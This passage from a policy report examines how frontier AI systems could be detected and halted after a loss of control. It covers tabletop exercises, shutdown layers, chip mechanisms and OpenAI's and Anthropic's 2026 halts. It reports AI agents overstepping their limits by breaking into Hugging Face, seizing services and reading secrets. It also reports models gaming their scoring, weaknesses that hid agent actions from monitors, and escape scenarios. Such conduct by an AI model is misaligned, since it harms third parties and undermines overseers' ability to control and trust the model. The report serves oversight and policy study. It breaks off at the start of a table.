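Detection matters most, because Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone notices. It is also weak at present, since developers do most of the testing, outsiders check little of it, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that for the impossible ones, useful spending has to happen before the incident, on resilience that leaves an AI system less to attack. The second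 turn of Robot Insurgency is close to that category, and its players reached much the same view.

The division of labour looks least satisfactory on escalation. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they ask developers to write the escalation protocols. Developers have reasons to set the threshold high, since raising the alarm could lose them customers or bring in regulators. Compulsory reporting would correct for this, but Somani and colleagues recommend only that governments consider it.

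Companies have at least partly taken up the advice to practise. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a republished Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies preparing for the public and political backlash after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning centres on educating members of Congress to shape the laws that would follow, rather than on practising how to contain such an event.

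### What a tabletop exercise can and cannot test

An exercise is best at revealing gaps in preparation. If the people who would advise on a shutdown cannot say which machines the government can switch off, that gap also exists outside the game, and somebody can check it. The players' choices are much weaker evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis. Players know that nobody has died and that they will go home after two hours, so they can recommend sabotage against China without facing any consequences. A real committee might be more careful, or it might be less careful because its members are exhausted and frightened.

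The Robot Insurgency sessions also did not make players choose between their requests. RAND's format asks people what they wish they had, and the sessions produced a long list, from backup food systems to rules of engagement for AI agents. Companies that run exercises professionally insist on firmer aims. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed for *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, said that people without a clear plan end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". RAND does have clear questions, but it collected ideas and did not score how well a group responded.

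Four sessions are also too few to rank policies, and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between them. It planned further sessions that would give players some of the missing tools, such as rapid attribution, to test whether those tools help. The results would be a better guide to which tools to fund than another list of what players want.

The designers decide much of an exercise before play begins. Smith and colleagues say that they deliberately emphasised loss of control and had investigators identify the culprit within one game week. Players of a different scenario, in which China stirs up unrest over AI in the United States, had no such help. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that they struggled to identify who was behind the campaign in time for the answer to be useful.

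Robot Insurgency also assumes that nobody can recall the AI agents. In the hacking incidents of 2026, by contrast, the agents belonged to known companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a scholar of technology law, argues that headlines about rogue agents wrongly suggest their makers could have done little, and that software with no stated limits can be expected to try every route to its goal. That is a fair point about responsibility, and a session would probably go differently if the players could telephone the agents' owner. But it doesn't show that anyone could recall agents that had already copied themselves onto other people's computers.

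Gradual loss of control is the hardest case for RAND's exercises, because they need a crisis to start from. RAND also tells players that the world has barely changed, so they judge how much harm a shutdown would do at today's level of dependence on AI. That dependence will probably rise, and its growth is what makes gradual loss of control dangerous. Organisations can monitor for loss of control without waiting for a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators for them to watch, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators, so that they can agree on responses before the risk reaches a critical level.

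RAND has nevertheless run exercises on slower problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games in which AI displaces workers and a few AI companies gain power to rival that of governments. The resulting recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start once job losses cross a set level. Players can design such a threshold in an afternoon, but they cannot rehearse keeping to it for six years, through changes of government and pressure to raise it. Designers could set the turns a year apart and have players approve one handover after another, but the players would then see years of change side by side, unlike people living through them.

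## How fast frontier AI systems can be switched off

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted to shut down dangerous machines but did not know where the machines were or whom to call. A model that runs only in its developer's data centres is much easier to shut down, and staff can probably do so within minutes once the developer decides to. Most of the delay comes before that decision, while people notice the problem and agree to act. A shutdown can still fail if copies of the model are running where the developer cannot reach them.

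*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three abilities that a government might need: restricting training, restricting inference (running a finished model) and restricting post-training (further adjustment after the main training). A government that can stop only training runs cannot stop a dangerous model that is already running. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide.

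### The layers of a halt

A request to a model arrives over a network. Software checks the user's credentials, such as a password or digital key, and a server (a computer fitted with AI chips) works out the answer. A program called a scheduler decides which jobs run on which servers, and all this equipment needs electricity. Staff can interrupt this process at any point, but some methods disrupt far more unrelated work than others. The times below are rough estimates for a single site with trained staff on duty.

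| Layer | Who can act | Time once someone gives the order | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access and credentials | The developer; customers, for their own accounts | Seconds to minutes | Products that rely on the cancelled accounts |
| Servers running the model | The developer's engineers; the cloud company that owns the servers | Minutes | Other software on the same machines |
| Scheduler | The few administrators of that group of servers | Minutes | Possibly every job in the group |
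| Network | Network staff at the developer or cloud company | Minutes | All online services at the site, including remote monitoring and repair |
| Electrical power | The site's operator; in part, the grid operator | Seconds to minutes | Everything in the building |

Cancelling access is the most selective step. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft claims the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But cancelling access leaves the model itself running, and it does nothing about a model that only the developer's own staff use, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

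Switching off the servers that run a model stops it, but the strongest systems run across many machines, and the software that keeps an online service available may replace a server that goes down. Engineers would therefore normally use the scheduler, which can stop every copy of the model in a cluster, a group of servers that works as one system.

In December 2024, OpenAI installed faulty monitoring software that took down the control plane, the layer of software that includes the scheduler, in most of its large clusters. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, OpenAI identified the problem within minutes, but the outage lasted about three hours and affected ChatGPT users and businesses that build on OpenAI's products. The accident gives some idea of what else could stop if staff had to take down the whole control plane because they no longer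 trusted it. A deliberate order to stop one model should do much less damage.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that AI agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in and its discovery. OpenAI revoked credentials, stopped runs and quarantined the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. An AI system with administrator rights might be able to reverse some of these steps, so a developer also needs ways to stop a model that don't depend on the software the model has been attacking.

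Disconnecting the network leaves the model running but unable to reach users or other computers. Investigators may prefer this to cutting the power, which would erase evidence held in the servers' memory. However, staff can also lose remote access. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The company needed about six hours to restore its services, partly because its engineers' tools depended on the failed network.

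Cutting the power to a data centre is the method that depends least on software. It is also the crudest, because it stops the cooling and storage systems and every other customer's work in the building. The site's operator can do it, and large data centres usually have some form of emergency shut-off for fires and electrical accidents. A utility has less control because batteries and generators take over when the grid supply fails, so a halt requires the operator's cooperation.

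### The grid trial in London

The best public evidence on how quickly an AI cluster can respond to an outside order to change its power use comes from a trial meant to help the electricity grid. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, describes the trial, which took place over five days in December 2025 at a London data centre belonging to the cloud company Nebius. EPRI's partners included National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, and Emerald AI, which makes the control software.

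The cluster had 96 Nvidia chips in three equipment racks and drew about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as 400 British homes. Emerald AI kept it busy with training jobs, mostly further training of existing models. National Grid and EPRI used an online portal to send 22 requests for power changes, some without warning, and Emerald AI's software selected which jobs to slow or pause.

In London, the testers used one surprise request to simulate a shock similar to the one that hit the British grid on 9 August 2019. That day, two power plants stopped supplying the grid within seconds of each other after a lightning strike. Automatic protection then disconnected about 5 percent of national demand, and some 1.1 million customers lost power. In response to the request, the cluster cut its power use by 30 percent in under 40 seconds. In a separate test, it cut its use by 40 percent in roughly a minute.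 The software met all of the more than 200 power targets the testers set.

A 30 percent cut reduces power without switching the system off, since about 91 of the 130 kilowatts were still flowing afterwards. The software deliberately protected the most important jobs, which lost almost no speed. In one ten-hour test with a 10 percent cut, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8 percent of their normal performance. This design suits a grid emergency but not the halting of a dangerous model, which may well be its developer's most important job. An emergency halt would need an order that can override the priorities.

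The trial was also small. EPRI and its partners planned a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia for 2026, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster, and acknowledged that cooling and electrical systems are harder to coordinate at that scale. The London trial ran only training jobs, so it did not test the effect on a service with millions of users. Emerald AI sells the software and would gain from a good result, although National Grid's involvement makes the figures somewhat more credible.

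Still, the speed is encouraging, because the machines responded to an outside signal in well under a minute, without anyone at the site having to approve the change. A developer could use the same tools to slow a suspicious training run while staff investigate. Developers are likely to agree to this sooner than to a full stop, because a mistake would do less harm.

Grid operators could also gain more control over data centres' electricity supply for reasons unrelated to AI safety. EPRI and its partners recommend "non-firm" connections, which let a data centre connect to the grid sooner if it accepts that the operator may reduce its supply when the network is under strain. In Britain, such an agreement can allow a reduction of up to 100 percent. In Canada, the utility Hydro-Québec can already order cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand at short notice for up to 300 hours a year. These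 arrangements cover power shortages, and an operator would need separate legal authority to use them against a dangerous AI system, but the equipment and communication channels would already be in place and in regular use.

### Noticing and deciding

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a time limit for deciding whether to pause a training run or test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the run or test. Even when everything goes to plan, up to an hour can pass between detection and the order to stop, whereas the London cluster cut its power in less than 90 seconds.

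The rule makes a pause the default when people are unsure, so nobody has to persuade others before stopping a run. Its weakness is that false alarms can also cause pauses. If a company got ten alerts a day and could not clear 5 percent of them in time, it would pause something every second day, and its researchers would soon ask for a longer deadline or a less sensitive alarm. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the second half-hour but leave software to decide which alarms are real.

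Being able to switch a system off quickly doesn't help if the monitors miss the problem. OpenAI's monitoring tools read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knows of the risk and designs its training to avoid teaching models to hide their intentions. OpenAI also says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so their success on it is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

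Anthropic has published results from a more demanding test, in which it ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reported that the monitoring missed half of the attacks on every run, caught eight on every run, and caught about a dozen on only some runs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A faster off-switch does not help against attacks that monitors never catch.

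### Several clouds, customers' copies and unfinished training

Developers rarely keep their models in one place. Claude and ChatGPT run in several data centres, according to a Vox article on the difficulty of shutting down a rogue AI system. Some of those data centres may belong to other companies. A full halt takes as long as the slowest data centre takes to stop. If five companies each have a 90 percent chance of completing a halt within an hour, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is about 59 percent (0.9⁵). Practising together would improve the odds, as would agreeing in advance to accept a single shutdown order.

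Models that customers run on their own systems are harder to switch off, because the developer may have no access to them. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and the company went to court. It told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks (Newsday, 2026). AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes an earlier court statement by Anthropic's Ramasamy, who wrote that the company has no back door or remote kill switch and can supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approve.

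Anthropic had a strong interest in making this claim, because the government was arguing that the company might interfere with military operations. But the claim is consistent with what one would expect of a classified network, and any customer who relies on a model for essential work has reason to want the same assurance. Such an arrangement prevents the developer from switching off the customer's copies, and in this case only the Pentagon could do so. A developer's emergency plan therefore needs an up-to-date list of customers who hold their own copies, with a contact at each who can switch them off at any hour.

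Training runs raise a different problem, because the people in charge will want to save their work before stopping. Developers regularly save the state of a run as a checkpoint so that they can resume after a fault. A run that saves every hour loses at most an hour of work if it stops without warning. That loss is small in an emergency, but it may not feel small to a team that has spent months on the run, and arguing about whether to save first could easily take longer than saving. A company can settle the question beforehand by ruling that emergency halts never wait for a checkpoint. Staff also need to secure existing checkpoints, because each one holds a working copy of the model from when it was saved.

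### Copies on hardware that nobody can locate

The appendix on emergencies by Barnett and colleagues covers AI systems that have escaped from their developer. The first task is to find out which physical machines the system is running on. If it has spread only to a few data centres, investigators may locate them easily, and shutting them down is fairly straightforward. If many copies are running on personal computers, finding them all could be effectively impossible, and Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down such a system.

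They therefore emphasize making it harder for a system to spread. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelancing websites could verify their customers' identities more strictly, since an escaped system might try to use all of these services. Governments and companies could find and fix security weaknesses before an emergency. A public campaign could ask people not to cooperate with a rogue system. Most of these measures would also reduce ordinary fraud and hacking, so they are easier to justify than equipment useful only in a catastrophe.

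Another proposal in the appendix is to fit circuit breakers to markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part doesn't bring down the rest. Stock exchanges already do this by suspending trading when prices fall too far. Such breakers would limit the damage both from a misbehaving AI system and from a halt, which could cause failures in whatever had come to rely on AI.

### RAND's last-resort options

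For the worst case, Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and large-scale cyber weapons only as subjects for further research. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines some extreme measures in more detail. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumes that an AI system has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, worldwide and without other countries' help, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

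One response is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and a worldwide effect would probably require hundreds. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulse would disable, because buildings weaken it by different amounts and the only realistic test would be to use it. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people need to respond to the AI system. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and he thinks that cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better if the authorities know which sites to target.

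Shutting down the global internet might slow a rogue system's spread and stop its copies from coordinating. But the internet has few points of central control. Its traffic passes through more than a thousand exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Many of the organisations that direct the traffic are outside the United States. Vermeer judges it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time. He thinks temporarily disrupting the systems that direct traffic may be feasible, but a capable AI system might keep communicating anyway. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, factories, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces. And it would only contain the AI system. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, and organise that work without the internet.

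The remaining response uses specialised AI tools, either to compete with the rogue system for computing resources or to find and remove it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two responses, and less destructive, but they are highly speculative. The more tightly people restrict such a tool, the less likely it is to defeat an unrestricted rogue system, but if they loosen the restrictions, they may lose control of the tool as well. A defending tool might have one advantage, since its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the machines it could take over.

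Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and because it starts from an extreme scenario, it doesn't show that people are helpless against an AI system that has reached a dozen servers at known companies. He concludes from the weakness of all three responses that governments should put great effort into preventing such a situation. He also recommends that they work out joint responses before a crisis, because coordinated local action is likely to do less harm than anything one country attempts alone.

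### Open weights and systems abroad

Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run a copy. The developer cannot recall these copies or switch them off, which limits the ability to halt AI systems more than any technical weakness in data centres does. Officials in RAND's European exercises faced the same limit.

The problem grows as open models improve. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of those that broke into Hugging Face. If that happens, a halt at a handful of frontier companies would protect people only against abilities that open models don't yet have. Publishing a model has benefits, since it lets independent researchers study the model closely and small companies use it without a frontier developer's permission. But publication cannot be undone,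 so developers need to consider a possible halt before release.

Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release essential to most of the plans they assess. They see no technological obstacle to such limits, so the difficulty is political. Developers could in principle make models that run only on particular hardware, or that resist retraining for dangerous purposes, but Barnett and colleagues put both ideas at the lowest level of readiness. Large open models need a lot of computing power, which many users rent from cloud companies. A government could therefore restrict much of the use of an open model through those companies, provided the model is too large for ordinary computers.

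A government may have no power to shut down an AI system in another country, even if the system is technically simple to switch off. An American developer can stop its own servers in Europe, but an American emergency order would not by itself bind a Chinese company. Barnett and colleagues describe several ways to deal with this. In one plan, Last-minute Wake-up, governments act only after serious harm. They first handle the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips and strict limits on training. They would also have to ban some research, since better methods could allow a dangerous model to be trained on fewer chips.

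Another plan would stop the production of advanced AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make them, and rival governments could use satellite images and electricity readings to check that a factory had shut. This would slow the development of future systems but wouldn't stop those already running. Under a plan by Dan Hendrycks and others, countries would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. In RAND's Cyber Surprise games, players readily resorted to sabotage when they were unsure who had attacked them, which is a reason to doubt that countries would only threaten it.

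Governments already have working tools for the earlier steps. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres. They urge governments to begin tracking chips internationally soon, because delay makes the task harder.

### Switches built into chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that let an outside party check or restrict how its owner uses it. They could extend a halt to chips in private hands or in other countries. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed an "operating license" for AI chips. The chip would work only with a valid authorisation, which the issuing authority could refuse to renew.

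Under such a scheme, the length of the licence would determine how fast a halt could take effect. If every licence lasted 30 days and renewal dates fell evenly across the month, refusing all renewals would switch off half of the chips after 15 days and the last ones after 30, which is far too slow for an abrupt loss of control. A one-day licence would complete the halt within a day, but a day-long failure at the licensing authority would also stop every hospital and bank that depended on the chips. Governments would also object that buying licensed chips gives whoever issues the licences the power to switch off their AI industries, and they might prefer to build chips of their own.

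Other mechanisms would show where a chip is. In one method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The check cannot stop a chip, but it could reveal that a shipment had left the country it was sold to.

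These mechanisms are still immature. In preliminary ratings from July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated them "low", meaning that no working prototypes exist and important aspects remain undefined. They rated restrictions applied by the data centre itself, such as kill switches for chips, as ready to use. Little had changed by September 2026, when Axios reported that versions of the licensing technology already existed but that, according to the think tank, engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanisms into every such chip.

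Older chips would remain a problem even after such an agreement. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. If every chip added during such a period had a working mechanism, about 90 percent of capacity would have one by the end. The other 10 percent would be the chips that existed at the start, which could still run any model already in use then.

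## Halts that AI companies carried out in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work after AI agents misbehaved, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model days after its release. These halts show how long detection, decision and execution take. Detection lasts from the first harmful act until someone who could stop it learns of it, decision from then until someone orders a stop, and execution from the order until the systems have stopped. Most of the dates come from the companies, which have an interest in making their responses look prompt.

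### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until late on 4 July, when an internal service they had been using heavily went down. The next day responders found that agents had taken over the service. The responders switched it off, cancelled the agents' credentials and began repairs. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet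 at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The attack on Hugging Face's live systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

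At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert warned OpenAI of suspicious activity inside its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after one agent solved its test problem. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. On 20 July, responders found material from Hugging Face among the agents' files, told Hugging Face, and blocked the test from running.

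OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. It reported that it had shut down all workloads using the experimental model's family by 23 July, and that all training and running of the model itself and of models derived from it ended on 25 July. Four days later, staff found one more checkpoint in light use and shut it down. The company's products kept running throughout. OpenAI decided case by case which other workloads could resume, and required each to have a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review.

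Stopping one run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since other runs of the same model would have continued. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The outside review therefore doesn't cover the decision of 27 June or the response that began on 19 July.

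The delay was far longer in another case, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June and the company told the government on 10 September. Those 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it took to report it. A government that learns of an intrusion after twelve weeks cannot use emergency powers to interrupt it. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

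### OpenAI's August pause

On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

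OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and computers adjust it towards the attempts that score best. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued so that staff could study how the models behaved. Many other workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

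Before they could restart, workloads that run code written by a model needed stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems, with the strictest protection for those involving Astra. An outside engineer could check this isolation. The largest run also had to wait for more evidence that the models behaved as their makers intended. The announcement did not specify how much evidence would be enough, and OpenAI alone judged whether there was enough. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

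OpenAI didn't give the date on which the two-week pause began, so outsiders can't work out how long the company took to decide on it. It did report that closer monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, although the figure varies widely. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to cut back on monitoring once the alarm has faded.

### Anthropic's pauses

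OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure prompted Anthropic to search its records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by an outside evaluator. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so Anthropic may have taken three months to notice. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Claude Mythos 5.

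Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a task together with the software that scores the model's attempts. Less risky training continued, and customers kept their access because the pauses applied only to unreleased models.

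*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares Anthropic's pause of several weeks with OpenAI's two-week pause. Length alone is a poor guide to which company gave up more, because Anthropic stopped only part of its reinforcement learning, while OpenAI stopped all reinforcement learning for the models it was preparing to release.

Before restarting, Anthropic built software that monitors each test as it runs. If a model tries to leave the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task without waiting for approval and alerts a person. Outside evaluators had to commit to keeping tests offline by default, checking the environment before each test, telling the model what was off limits and monitoring it live. By 31 August, both kinds of cyber test and most of the paused training had resumed. Some high-risk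 environments remained paused until they had a manual review or better monitoring software, and Anthropic gave no date for restarting them.

Anthropic had also halted work earlier in the year, before any emergency. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to game its scoring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than staff could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use as faulty, and reinstated them only after repairs. A freeze like this suits gradual loss of control because it responds to a slow decline in checking that no single incident would have revealed.

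Better alarms would not have solved the whole problem. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, which left faulty environments in training for longer. OpenAI's on-call team made a similar mistake on 27 June. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### The September pause

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause therefore began on the day of the incident.

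During the halt, OpenAI removed internet access from its training environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. This does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

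OpenAI made the restart public three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. So OpenAI had resumed frontier training well before December, largely on its own assessment that this was safe.

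### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that both models would go offline for all customers. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could not cut off foreign nationals alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available.

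Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The article, published almost exactly 24 hours after the letter arrived, also reported that Anthropic had already shut off access. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore withdraw its newest model within a day, even though it also sold the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds.

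The legal authority for the order was much less secure than the technical means of carrying it out. The department's export control bureau used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

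Under either provision, the government would have to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Users send questions and receive answers but never receive the model's weights, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign company might train a rival model on very many answers, but the same rules do not generally treat possible access to a technology as its release. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls.

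The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the finding narrow and later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter contained no details that would let others judge how serious it was. The case involved people misusing the model, not a loss of control over it. It is useful as evidence about emergency halts mainly because it shows how quickly the model was withdrawn and how weak the legal basis was.

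Because the letter did not explain the concern, the two sides had to work out the conditions for ending the halt while it was under way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

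### Where the time went

The August pause has no published start date, so it cannot be timed in the same way. The other halts divide roughly as follows.

| Halt | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | 8 days from the first access to Hugging Face's systems | 5.5 hours after the alert of 19 July; 22 days after the alert of 27 June | 4 days for the model family; 10 days for the last checkpoint |
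| Anthropic, outside cyber tests | Up to about 3 months | A few weeks at most | Not published |
| OpenAI, September | Less than a day | Less than a day | Pause began the same day |
| US government, Claude Fable 5 | About 3 days after release, together with the decision | Included in the detection time | A day at most |

The incidents in which agents did the most harm took the longest to detect. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, and the alert reached OpenAI six days after it ended, too late for any off-switch to help. Late detection is probably even more common than the table suggests, because the table omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

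How long a decision took depended on whether people took the warning seriously. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue. They responded much faster in September, when the company had a rule that teams must pause an activity if they cannot clear an alarm within 30 minutes. The rule may have helped, but staff were also far more alert after July, and one incident is not enough to separate the two effects.

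Companies quickly halted particular tests and products that ran under their control. Halting the experimental model was slower, and the last steps took longer than the decision that led to them. OpenAI had to find every workload and checkpoint of a model family inside the company, and it still missed one for several days. Some of that time may have gone on further decisions about which related models to include, but OpenAI's dates do not separate these from the technical work. A current list of every running copy, which a developer can prepare before anything goes wrong, would shorten the search.

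## Two US bills for emergency shutdown orders

In June 2026, no law clearly allowed a US official to halt a dangerous AI model, so the government used export rules that may not have applied to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off electricity fast enough to stop an escaped system. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go through the courts.

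Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown. They are the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The Kill Switch Act deals almost entirely with shutting models down. The FRONTIER Act is a much longer bill about safety plans, incident reports and outside verification, with emergency orders covered in section 8.

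### What the bills would allow

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
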